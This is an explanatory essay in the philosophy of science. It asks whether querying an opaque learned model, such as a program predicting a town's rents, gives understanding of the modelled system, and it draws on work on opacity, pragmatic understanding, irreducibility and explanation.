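# Understanding a system by running and querying a model of it, compared with explaining its internal mechanism

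## What is the difference between querying a model and inspecting its mechanism?

People use models to work out how some part of the world will behave when waiting to find out is impractical. Weather services model the atmosphere, and central banks model the economy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), computer simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War and has since spread through the natural and social sciences. For most of that time, people wrote down the assumptions inside their models. With machine learning, a computer can fit a model to past data, and the model may predict well even though nobody, including its makers, can explain how it reaches its answers. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a person who can run and query such a model understands the part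 of the world it represents or only has a source of correct answers.

### A town and its rents

Suppose a town council is considering a tax on empty flats and wants to know how it would affect rents. The council has bought a program that predicts the town's average rent. To build it, the supplier had a computer adjust several million numbers until they fitted twenty years of tenancy records, building permits and wages. Nobody wrote a theory of housing into it. An official can enter a tax rate and get a predicted rent for each of the next thirty-six months, but can't learn from the code how the program arrived at those predictions.

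The town's housing market is the *target system*, the part of the world that the model is about. The program is a *learned model* because its numbers come from data rather than from a theory. It runs a *simulation* when it computes each month's rents from those of the month before. The official makes a *query* by choosing an input, here the tax rate, and reading the output. Not every query needs a simulation, because a different program might compute the rent in year three from the tax rate in a single step.

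The council's introduction of the tax would be an *intervention*, a change that someone imposes on a variable from outside. Looking up rents in other towns with such a tax is observation, and it can mislead because those towns may have adopted the tax in response to rents that were already climbing. Once the tax is in force, the claim that rents would have risen faster without it is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different.

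A *mechanism* is the parts of a system and the way they interact to produce its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses the greenhouse effect as an example. Visible and ultraviolet sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb the infrared, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out. In the town, a mechanism might be that owners who face the tax let flats that stood empty, more flats come up for rent, and landlords who cannot find tenants lower the rent they ask.

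### Two things to understand, and two ways of studying each

The program also has a mechanism, which consists of millions of numbers and the arithmetic that turns a tax rate into a rent. A person who claims to understand "how it works" may therefore mean the market or the program, and the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates this distinction with a petrol gauge. A driver who glances at the gauge forms a belief about the petrol, and the gauge is the vehicle of that belief. The driver could also study the gauge itself, which would make it the object. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, similarly distinguishes understanding a computer simulation from using one to understand a target system.

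Understanding how a model works and learning about its object from it can each happen without the other. Hannon points out in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* that a person can understand astrology, though what they understand is the content of a false theory. Similarly, an engineer could know every number in a bad rent program and learn nothing reliable about rents. A driver who has no idea how a fuel gauge works can still learn from it that the tank is half empty. But that is only one fact about the tank, and it is much harder to say whether a far richer instrument could give someone *understanding* of its object if they didn't know how the instrument worked.

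People can study the market or the program by changing something and seeing what comes out, or by looking inside. Strictly speaking, changing something in the market itself is an experiment, and the word "query" applies only to a model.

| | Querying | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| **The housing market** (target system) | The council taxes empty flats in one district for a year and records the rents. | Researchers sit down with landlords and follow how a tax bill changes the rent they ask. |
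| **The program** (model) | The official enters tax rates from zero to five per cent and notes the predicted rents. | Engineers trace which of the program's internal numbers carry the effect of the tax rate. |

Inspecting a learned model is possible but laborious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network, a learned model built from many simple connected units, that researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit inside it whose activity indicated whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed. They hadn't asked for such a unit and wouldn't have learned of it from the predicted characters alone.

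Querying and inspecting the same model can also lead to different conclusions. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board without error by looking up every sequence of moves in a stored table. Someone would have to inspect the program to find the table, because queries show only its perfect predictions. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game, so they judge whether a network contains a *world model*, roughly a representation of the states of the system it deals with, by what is inside the network rather than by its score. Other researchers use behavioural definitions. The choice of definition matters in practice because a high score on familiar cases doesn't show how well a model will do on unfamiliar ones.

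The official's position looks rather odd, because the official has only queried the program, which is the table's bottom left cell, but wants to claim understanding of something in the row above.

### Opacity

*Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot know or understand why a model gives its output. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In 2009 he defined a process as opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases him as saying that a process is opaque when the decision-maker cannot survey the steps from input to output in time.

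Beisbart finds this unclear because it depends on what counts as an element. Scientists know the elements well enough if "solve the equations" counts as one, but nobody knows them all if every addition does, and it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition, in which a computation is opaque when no human could check all its steps by hand. Beisbart replies with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation. She knows that a certain variable exceeded 1 at a certain step and knows all the values at the step before. But she may still not see which of those earlier values was the reason, or know what would have happened had one of them been different. Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up find it difficult to know and understand why its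 outcomes arise.

An official may be unable to understand a system for two different reasons. The supplier may keep the code secret, in which case a court order or a better contract would solve the problem. Or the supplier may publish everything, but the system remains opaque because no one can follow several million numbers at once. This can happen even when the rules are simple. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a few short rules, yet Beisbart notes that people find it very hard to understand how its outcomes arise. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* sensibly argues that a policy on opacity should depend on what causes the opacity. The discussion from here on assumes that the town's supplier has disclosed everything, and concerns only the opacity that remains.

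A scientist can know a lot about a climate model's result and still not understand it. In one run, the British Met Office's model HadCM3 projected that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart argues that scientists can know why it gave that figure, in the sense that they know the starting state and the equations, and have tested whether the computer solves the equations well enough. But they can hardly work out for themselves how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. The council's official is in a worse position, because the official has no equations about landlords to consult.

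Climate scientists can and do run the model again with the clouds changed. Beisbart accepts that such reruns help people overcome opacity but denies that they show a model was never opaque. Reruns take a lot of computing time, and people learn mostly the direction of an effect from them, not its size. The objection about computing time is much weaker for a program that returns a figure in a second. The remaining question, which Beisbart raises but does not settle, is whether the scientist reasons about the altered case alone or together with the machine.

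### Kinds of understanding

"Understanding" is no more of a single thing than "how it works". Hannon finds three senses of the word in recent philosophy.

*Explanatory understanding* means grasping a correct account of why something happens, such as why the town's rents jumped in a particular year. Grasping an account takes more than being able to repeat it. In a case from Duncan Pritchard that Hannon discusses, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy can repeat this, and on Pritchard's view he knows it, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down.

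*Objectual understanding*, which Hannon prefers to call holistic, is a grasp of a whole subject and how its parts are related. For example, a person with this understanding of the town grasps how its wages, building, migration and rents depend on one another, whether or not anybody has asked about a particular year.

*Pragmatic understanding* is the ability to predict, control or otherwise work successfully with a system. In Hannon's example, a ballplayer who understands how to catch a fly ball may have nothing useful to say about how he does it. By this definition, an official who could reliably hold rents near a chosen level by adjusting taxes and permits would have pragmatic understanding of the market.

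Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, argues that ability alone is not enough for understanding. Good eyesight is an ability, but nobody understands more of the world for having it. A radiologist's skill at spotting tumours is different, because the radiologist developed it through practice and deserves credit for it. For Stuart, pragmatic understanding requires skills for manipulating a system robustly and successfully, and the person must be responsible for having gained them. An official who has spent years learning which queries to a model to trust might therefore qualify, but one who types in a tax rate on the first morning would not. Stuart adds that skill with an AI tool is primarily understanding of the tool, and only derivatively understanding of whatever the tool helps people to deal with.

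These kinds overlap. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy take grasping to be an ability, such as a mechanic's ability to anticipate how a change in one part of an engine will affect the others. If they are right, grasping an explanation always involves some know-how, as Stuart concludes. The official with the program can also answer questions about what would happen if something changed, but only by querying the program.

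### The thesis

The claim under examination is that *a person who becomes able to predict a system and plan interventions on it by querying an opaque model thereby understands that system*. If the system is the housing market and the model is a computer program, the person must understand the market, and skill with the program is not enough. The person must also be able to plan interventions, so someone who can forecast next year's rents but cannot say what a tax would do does not meet this standard. The person gains these abilities through queries alone, without an explanation of how the market or the program works.

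In the strong version of the thesis, an official who can predict rents and plan taxes in this way understands the market as fully as anyone could, and an explanation would at most be convenient. In the weak version, this ability is one of several kinds of understanding, and the official may still lack the explanatory kind.

Lenhard (2005) defends the weak version in *Surprised by a Nanowire*. His main example is a simulation that the physicist Uzi Landman and his co-workers published in 1990. They brought a simulated nickel tip close to a sheet of gold and were amazed to see gold atoms jump across to it. When they pulled the tip away, a gold wire about a nanometre wide formed behind it, and experimenters confirmed the effect some years later. The simulation was based on well-known physical laws, but researchers could not trace how those laws produced the wire. Lenhard argues that researchers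 who experiment on such a model can learn to control phenomena, which he calls pragmatic understanding. He considers this "a kind of surrogate" for understanding in the established sense, and grants that explanations from theory are superior where scientists can get them.

Advocates of the strong version are harder to find. Barman and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark Stuart quotes, hold a view that sounds close to it: scientific understanding is an ability and should be measured by behaviour. But their benchmark also requires the person or machine to be able to produce explanations, which the official cannot do.

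A critic can refute the strong version by finding one part of understanding that explanations supply and queries do not. The weak version is harder to refute, but it risks becoming only a choice about what to call "understanding". The philosopher J. D. Trout, whom Hannon quotes, suspects that the word covers "an unprincipled stew" of states and capacities. If he is right, adding one more is a minor change. To have any content, the weak version must mean that the official understands the market itself. A councillor who telephones a well-informed friend before every vote also gets right answers about rents, but hardly anyone would say that this councillor understands the housing market. A defender of the weak version therefore has to say what the official has that the councillor lacks.

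## Why might the ability to predict and control a system count as understanding it?

The councillor who telephones a friend gets one answer per call and uses it only to vote. Defenders of the weak version think that people who work with a model can gain something besides answers, but disagree about what it is. Some of their arguments apply much better to a simulation built from known laws than to a learned model like the town's rent program.

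### Understanding by control

Landman said of his simulated wire that "gold is not supposed to do this". Lenhard attributes the surprise to a "complexity barrier". People may know the laws that govern each part of a system but be unable to work out what a great many parts will do together, because the equations are too hard to solve. A simulation gets round the barrier by computing that behaviour.

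Surprise alone proves little, since a faulty program can also surprise people. The later confirmation matters more, and Lenhard credits it to atomic force microscopy, which uses a very fine probe to measure tiny forces at a surface. In *Reversible Manipulations of Room Temperature Mechanical and Quantum Transport Properties* (1996), Landman, Luedtke and colleagues used both experiments and simulations to study gold nanowires, stretching and compressing them reversibly. In *Atomic force microscopy captures quantized plastic deformation in gold nanowires* (2000), Marszalek, Greenleaf and colleagues pulled on such wires and found that they lengthen in steps, each a small multiple of 1.76 ten-billionths of a metre.

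Lenhard's other example involves control as well as prediction. Landman's group simulated two surfaces sliding past each other with lubricant in a nanometre-sized gap between them. The long lubricant molecules lined up in layers and behaved more like a soft solid than a liquid, which raised the friction. The researchers then made the gap widen and narrow rhythmically as the surfaces slid, which broke up the layers and reduced the friction. This intervention on a simulated system gave engineers something to try on a real one. Lenhard calls such results "design rules" and the ability to find and use them "understanding by control".

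Paul Humphreys argued that opacity reduces people's understanding of a model, because they understand it by splitting the path from input to output into steps and accepting each one. Lenhard agrees that this is a loss if understanding means insight. But he argues that researchers accept or reject a simulation as a whole, based on how it behaves, and that they can learn how it responds by varying its settings and watching the results. He compares this with medicine, where researchers learn a lot about drugs from experiments on animals whose bodies remain partly opaque to them, and then check the results in clinical trials. He admits that checking results is a major problem for simulations, especially at the nanoscale, where a simulation may be the only way to see what happens.

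I think the lubricant example proves less about learned models than it first appears to. Landman's group could watch the simulated molecules line up and scatter, and "the shaking breaks up the layers" already begins to describe a mechanism. The town's program doesn't simulate landlords, so its users can't watch what landlords do in the same way.

Lenhard gives a closer example. Chemists use density functional theory to calculate the properties of large molecules, replacing the many interacting electrons with an average density. They usually can't determine one term of the theory exactly, so their programs adjust its parameters by numerical experiment. Walter Kohn and John Pople shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in chemistry for this work, and a US Department of Energy report held the method up as a model of "quantitative understanding". Scientists therefore already use the word "understanding"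 for a method in which fitted numbers replace part of the theory, though they may be wrong to do so.

Understanding a system can't consist only of being able to control it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* points out that people cannot intervene on the past, or on things they can't reach, but may still show understanding by anticipating what happens. Astronomers, for example, can understand planets without being able to move them.

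### Feynman's test and skill with a theory

Richard Feynman, following Paul Dirac, said that he understood an equation if he could work out the characteristics of its solution without solving it. Lenhard treats this as the classic statement of the view he opposes. A physicist can see from the equation for a swing with friction that the swinging must die away, without calculating where the swing will be at any moment. The official at the council, by contrast, can't say anything about a tax rate until the program has run.

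TeachThought's *Richard Feynman On Knowing Versus Understanding* reproduces a passage in which Feynman describes Maya astronomers who predicted eclipses very precisely by counting and subtracting, without discussing what the moon was or even whether it went around. He thought that people who only guess at equations may guess better because they have no prejudices, although a picture of the mechanism might also help them guess.

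Lenhard reverses Feynman's test. He argues that after enough runs, a researcher develops a feeling for what the model will do, and that this feeling comes from experience with the model, not from any insight into its equations. We can easily check whether the official has this feeling by asking, before anyone runs the query, which way rents will go and roughly how far. An official who is usually right passes something very like Feynman's test, while one who is usually wrong knows little more than how to operate the program.

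Someone who had telephoned the councillor's friend about hundreds of invented cases, and had begun to guess the replies, might also pass the covered-screen test. So the important difference between the official and the councillor may be how much each has explored, rather than whether they ask a machine or a person.

De Regt and Dieks (2003) also make skill central to understanding in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. They hold that a scientist must be able to derive predictions from a theory as well as possess it, which takes skills that not everybody has. De Regt later gave a test close to Feynman's, which is quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. By this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. For example,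 someone skilled in using the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed tin makes the molecules strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise.

Context matters because people's skills differ. In Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), an interview, de Regt says that Erwin Schrödinger found Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics unintelligible because it was purely abstract mathematics that nobody could picture. Schrödinger thought physicists needed pictures to understand. De Regt sees pictures as tools that help many people use a theory but that others may not need.

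Lenhard takes from de Regt and Dieks the idea that understanding requires the ability to derive predictions. Simulations supply predictions where theory alone cannot, so he concludes that they supply a kind of understanding. But de Regt and Dieks require both a theory and the skill to use it, and the ability to predict meets only one of those requirements. De Regt later helped to design a 2024 benchmark that measures understanding by behaviour, including answers to questions about what, why and what if. Yet he told Brain Inspired that he was "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding", partly because the benchmark drops the requirement of an intelligible theory. He was talking about machines, but the same doubt applies to the official, who has no theory of rents.

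### What-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward offers the official a better argument. He holds that a causal explanation of an event shows how things would have gone differently under other conditions. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe the corresponding view of understanding, on which "seeing" how things hang together is the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. The father who understands why his house burned down can say whether it would have burned with sound wiring or with the power off, but his son can't.

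A model that people can query seems to answer such questions in large numbers. If the rent program has five inputs and the official tries ten settings of each, there are 100,000 combinations. At one second per query, the program can run them all in a little over a day, which no economist could match working by hand from a theory. This argument supports the official's case more strongly than Lenhard's does, because it starts from a leading account of explanation and doesn't require anyone to accept a new and lesser kind of understanding.

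The range of questions a system can answer may matter more than the number it gets right, however. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up measured distances in a table and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other calculates the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. It gets only 76 per cent right, because it ignores air resistance. The table is better judged by test score, but it can't give an answer for a time that nobody measured or for a fall on the Moon. The formula can be used for the Moon by changing *g*. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls 19.6 metres in two seconds on Earth falls about 3.2 metres on the Moon.

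The rent program lies somewhere between the two. It returns a figure for any tax rate, including rates that no town has tried. But it has no input for a proposal to count a flat as occupied if a relative of the owner sleeps there once a month. Someone who knew how owners respond to the tax could at least predict that many would claim a relative sleeps there. Even when the program has the right input, its figure may reflect only what has been observed, not what would happen if the town intervened.

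The program also produces the answers, while the official is the one who is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues allow that a "distributed system", such as a person and a program together, may be what understands. The pair might then have the ability Woodward describes, although neither has it alone. That position is coherent, but the thesis was about the person's understanding.

### Systems that have to be run

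For some systems, there may be no explanation to find that is better than running a model. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system *weakly emergent* if people can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and outside conditions, "but only by simulation" (quoted in Baker's *Emergence and Simulation*). The standard example is the Game of Life. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. That number isn't apparent from the rules, and people found it by running the pattern.

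Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if no method of finding its state after a million steps is essentially quicker than going through all of them. A savings account at fixed interest is not irreducible, since a single formula gives the balance in a thousand years without working through the years between. Wolfram suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to understand. If he is right, it seems unfair to say that people who run a simulation of such a system lack understanding, because nobody could understand it better.

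In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that this assumes people want to know everything. People usually want the broad picture, and there may be a shortcut to that even when there is none to the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the idea on the simplest cellular automata, rows of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns one of two colours to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

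Their method was to group the cells into blocks, replace each block with a single coarse cell, and look for a new rule that the coarse cells obey. The new rule has to pass an exact test. Running the detailed rule and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring the starting row and then running the coarse rule. With blocks of three cells, the condition is

*P*(*f*³(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*))

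where *a* is any starting row, *f* the detailed rule, *P* the blurring and *g* the coarse rule. The detailed rule runs three times for each run of the coarse one.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured a coarse cell black only when all three cells in its block were black. The coarse cells then obey rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black stretches therefore shrink from both ends at a steady rate, so it is easy to predict when they will vanish. A stretch of 300 black cells under rule 146 is gone after 150 steps, whatever the pattern around it.

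They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, though many of these were no simpler than the originals. They could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the chance of finding a coarse version approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

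It is less clear how far this answers Wolfram. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be provably irreducible, and the simple shortcut they found for it is trivial. A certain pattern of five cells can appear in the starting row but never arises afterwards, so a coarse row that records only this pattern goes blank after one step and stays blank. That prediction is correct but uninformative. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may depend on finding the right level of description. This is reasonable for a council that cares about average rents and not about each tenant's, but rule 110 is weak evidence for it.

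Irreducibility is also hard to use in defense of a learned model. The rent program calculates a figure in a second, without simulating each landlord and tenant over thirty-six months. If its figures are good, average rents can be predicted without simulating the whole market, so the market is not irreducible at that level and the program is a shortcut. The shortcut may be several million numbers long and too complex for anyone to understand, but that difficulty comes from the program and from human limits. Wolfram's argument gives no reason to think that a shorter shortcut is impossible.

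### Judging theories by their predictions

Economists have their own tradition of judging models without regard to their internal workings. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand, and not reject it because its assumptions are unrealistic. No theory's assumptions are fully realistic, because all theories leave out most of the world.

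Friedman's best-known illustration is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he plays "as if he knew the complicated mathematical formulas" for the paths of the balls. Nobody believes that he does these calculations. Friedman was confident in the hypothesis because he thought a player who could not reach much the same result would not be an expert. He held that economists may likewise suppose that firms act as if they calculated how to maximise their returns, because firms that fell far short would not last. By this standard, the lack of a true account of landlords does not count against the rent program.

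A critic in Evonomics replies that the analogy "tells us nothing about billiard players" and that the argument is circular. The circularity seems to be that "expert" means someone who makes the shots, so the claim that experts play as if they knew the formulas is true by definition. The claim doesn't explain how they make the shots, so it can't help answer a question such as how a player's game would suffer if he lost the sight of one eye.

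I think the reply is right about players, but it doesn't answer Friedman's main point, since his observer only wanted to know where the balls would go. Friedman, however, was telling economists which theories to use. He gave the council a reason to rely on an accurate program, but he didn't show that relying on it amounts to understanding. He also didn't address the danger that a rule which predicts well today will fail once a new policy changes how people behave, an objection economists later called the Lucas critique.

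Friedman's tolerance of false assumptions has a counterpart in the philosophy of understanding. A critic in Mises Wire complains that Friedman could have faulted the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, only for predicting badly. De Regt (2015) takes a similar view in *Scientific understanding*, arguing that a theory must be intelligible to give understanding but need not be true. He told Brain Inspired that phlogiston gave eighteenth-century chemists some understanding, though oxygen gives more. A false model may therefore still give understanding, but those chemists had a theory they could think with, which an opaque program doesn't provide.

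### Learned skill

Stuart requires a learned skill for which the person deserves credit. This takes more than having a supply of answers, but less than having a theory. Skills in his sense are specific to a kind of task, come in groups, and are better the more changes of circumstance they work under. Someone who has them understands what a thing makes it possible to do, as a good pianist understands a piano. The person doesn't have to be able to state the method. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often acquired their skills before anybody had made the corresponding methods explicit.

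The requirement of credit also excludes current AI systems. Stuart says an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them to be responsible for something. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, does not know what a protein is. Stuart takes most philosophers of AI to hold that such programs can't be responsible, and he accepts this view without trying to prove it. A more accurate program would not change his verdict, because he finds such programs lacking in responsibility, not accuracy.

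If understanding is just the ability to predict and control, then a program that predicts rents better than an official does also understands them better. Some people would accept this awkward consequence. Stuart objects that calculators and telescopes already far outdo people at what they do, and nobody credits them with an intellectual achievement.

But the credit requirement also has drawbacks. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski points out that understanding a stop sign is no achievement, and Stuart has to call such cases a "deviant kind" of pragmatic understanding, which looks like an ad hoc fix. It suggests that credit may reflect how much we admire a person's understanding rather than whether the person has any. Chen and colleagues treat conditions on how an ability came about as optional additions to an account of understanding, and Stuart's examples don't show that these conditions are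 necessary.

He also credits groups with understanding more readily than his definition seems to allow. He writes that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, since the program contributes abilities and the scientists contribute skill and responsibility. That would include a laboratory that installed AlphaFold yesterday and has hardly had time to learn anything.

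In the town example, Stuart's account does distinguish a practised official from the councillor with the telephone. It doesn't settle whether the official's skill amounts to understanding the housing market, because Stuart counts understanding of a tool's target as derivative and allows the target to be fictional. An official who had mastered a bad rent program would therefore understand a fictional town rather than the real one.

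## What does an explanation give that correct answers do not?

Suppose the rent program is good enough that the official who has mastered it is right about the real town. Many philosophers would say the official still lacks something that an explanation provides, though they disagree about what it is.

### Barometers and flagpoles

The philosopher Carl Hempel, with Paul Oppenheim, argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive a statement of it from general laws and particular circumstances. If the event has not happened yet, the same derivation is a prediction. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ only in when people carry them out. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, quotes Hempel's remark that such an argument shows that the event "was to be expected", and in this sense lets us understand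 why it happened.

A barometer is the usual example of correct prediction without explanation. When its reading drops sharply, a storm tends to follow, so a sailor can predict the storm from the reading. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because falling air pressure causes both.

The flagpole example, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, shows that even a correct derivation from exact laws can fail to explain its result. If the sun stands at an angle *a* above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* = *h*/tan *a*. At 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole has a ten-metre shadow. Anyone who knows the angle can work out the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow, and both derivations meet Hempel's standard. Yet the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow and not the reverse, since whoever put up the pole presumably chose its height.

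A derivation can also include facts that have nothing to do with the result. In an example from Henry Kyburg, someone casts a spell on table salt and drops it into water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so this salt will dissolve, but the spell contributes nothing. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), keeps the part of Hempel's view that says an explanation would have allowed people to predict the event, or at least its likelihood. But he adds that an explanation must do something more, such as name a law, a cause or a mechanism, and must leave out irrelevant information.

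The rent program could easily work like a barometer. Suppose builders apply for permits when they hear that a large employer is coming, and rents rise when its staff arrive. A program fitted to past records would correctly forecast higher rents after a rush of permits. But if a council tried to hold rents down by refusing permits, it would probably push them up.

Queries about interventions expose this kind of mistake. Forcing the barometer's needle down does not cause a storm, and lengthening the shadow by shining a lamp from lower down does not make the pole taller. A model that answered such queries correctly would have the direction of dependence right. The thesis is about a person who can plan interventions as well as predict, so the barometer example refutes Hempel's view but not the thesis. But the thesis sets a demanding standard that many accurate forecasters would fail.

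Correct answers about interventions may not be enough for an explanation. Chirimuuta considers networks that predict how brain cells respond to images. These networks can also predict how a cell would have responded to a different image, which is the sort of what-if question an explanation must answer on Woodward's account. She thinks they fall short if the account also requires a model to make explicit how the response depends on the image, but she leaves the matter open.

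Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, discuss a case from Douglas Hofstadter which suggests that someone can predict a system's behaviour correctly without being able to explain it well. Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. An operator lays out 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first one. The falling chains test whether any smaller number above 1 divides 641, and one stretch of dominoes falls only if they find a divisor. With 641, that stretch never falls. A person who could simulate every domino could predict the effect of removing any one of them. Asked why the stretch stays up, however, that person could say only that no neighbouring domino hit it. A much better answer is that it stays up because 641 is prime.

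A defender of queries can reply that the person should try other inputs. The stretch also stays up for 643 and 647 but falls for every number between them, and somebody who kept going might recognise the primes. That is a fair reply, but it means there was something further to find. Once the person has the idea of a prime number, they can predict what the machine will do with 653 without running it, and they can make the same prediction about a machine that does the same calculation with water pipes.

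### Steps that nobody can check

Humphreys objected that a long computation prevents people from understanding a model by accepting it one step at a time. A similar objection had already been raised in mathematics. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but they needed a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations had a certain property. Thomas Tymoczko complained that no mathematician could check this by hand. Beisbart reports Paul Teller's answer that the mathematicians did check every case and merely used a computer to do it. Humphreys went further than Tymoczko by calling a process *essentially* opaque to people if their nature prevents them from ever knowing all its relevant elements.

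People can check every step of an argument and still not understand it. Gupta and Pruthi quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. Many mathematicians, for example, can easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are the sum of two squares, but they struggle to understand it. Losing checkable steps therefore seems to threaten people's assurance that a result is correct more directly than it threatens their understanding.

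As with the Met Office's sea-level projection, people can also know broadly why a result came about without following the steps, because they know which laws went into the program. Beisbart therefore doesn't think opacity in Humphreys's sense is what stops people from understanding things through learned models. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody can describe what a network does in terms of the thing it models.

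Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, had already argued that the obstacle to explanation is that nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers inside a neural network. In the equation for a swing with friction, one number stands for the friction and another for the swing's natural frequency, so a physicist who changes a number knows what change in the world it describes. A computer that trains a network adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs fit, and people give meaning only to the inputs and outputs. Boge concludes that such networks are instruments that are useful for prediction but explain nothing by themselves. People can still use them to learn about mechanisms if they understand the inputs and outputs, work out what the network represents, and connect that to a mechanism using other knowledge.

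Beisbart agrees with much of this but thinks Boge is too quick to call the numbers empty, because they may contain explanatory information that nobody has found yet. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's example supports Beisbart. They described a unit whose activity indicated whether a reviewer was pleased, although nobody had assigned it that meaning in advance. Beisbart adds that finding such a unit isn't enough, because the network must also use it to reach its predictions.

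### Accuracy against understanding in the brain

Chirimuuta compares successive models of the same brain cells and finds that the more accurate ones taught researchers less. Her main case is the motor cortex, a brain area that helps control movement. Engineers record its cells' activity and use a program called a decoder to turn it into movements of a robotic arm or a cursor.

A decoder from 1986, the population vector algorithm, assumes that each cell has a favourite direction. If a person intends to move in direction *θ* and the cell's favourite is *θ*₀, the cell fires at a rate

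*r* = *b* + *k* cos(*θ* − *θ*₀)

where *b* is its average rate and *k* says how strongly direction affects it. The decoder adds up the favourite directions of all the cells, giving more weight to those that fire faster. If a cell that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the arm moves down and slightly to the left. Anybody can see this without a calculation. The model is also wrong in at least two ways, since typical cells do not follow the cosine rule and their favourite directions are not evenly spread. Researchers used it for nearly thirty years anyway.

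A later type of decoder, the Kalman filter, smooths out noise by combining the recordings with a prediction of where the arm is heading. It still assumes a linear relation between firing and movement. Researchers in Krishna Shenoy's group then trained a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, without assuming anything about what the cells represent. Users reached their targets faster with it than with a Kalman filter, but the researchers couldn't say, even roughly, how a cell's firing is related to the speed of an intended movement.

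Research on vision followed the same course. Early models of cells in the retina added up the light in one part of a cell's field of view and subtracted the light in another. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs. A network trained on 25 minutes of moving images did much better. The same network, trained only on flickering noise, still predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, so it had not just memorised its examples.

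Chirimuuta argues that this trade-off arises because the cells compute something complicated, so an accurate model must be complicated too. Researchers could understand the older models because they could draw them as wiring diagrams, knew their assumptions, could rely on outputs changing in proportion to inputs, and could write down the functions they computed. Even if someone wrote down the network's function, it would have too many terms for a person to understand intuitively.

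The network also doesn't help explain why cells compute this function and not another. A researcher can ask whether a simple function would be an efficient way for the brain to encode what the eye sees, but can't ask this about a function that nobody can extract from the network. Chirimuuta says the accurate networks show "what is to be expected, but not why", whereas if Hempel were right, they would have settled how these cells encode information.

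If the older models give more understanding, as she argues, then false models can give more understanding than accurate ones. She accepts this awkward consequence. Philosophers who think that understanding requires true beliefs will say that the older models gave researchers an error that was easy to grasp. She answers that nature is too complicated for people to take in without simplification, and that a false model may be true enough for a given purpose.

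The trade-off may also matter less in practice than it seems, because it is between models, and a scientist can use more than one. A council could reason with an economist's simple account of landlords and run the program to find out where that account is wrong. Chirimuuta also expects the trade-off only in particular cases, where a system has many tangled dependencies and people need predictions outside the laboratory. A housing market seems to fit that description.

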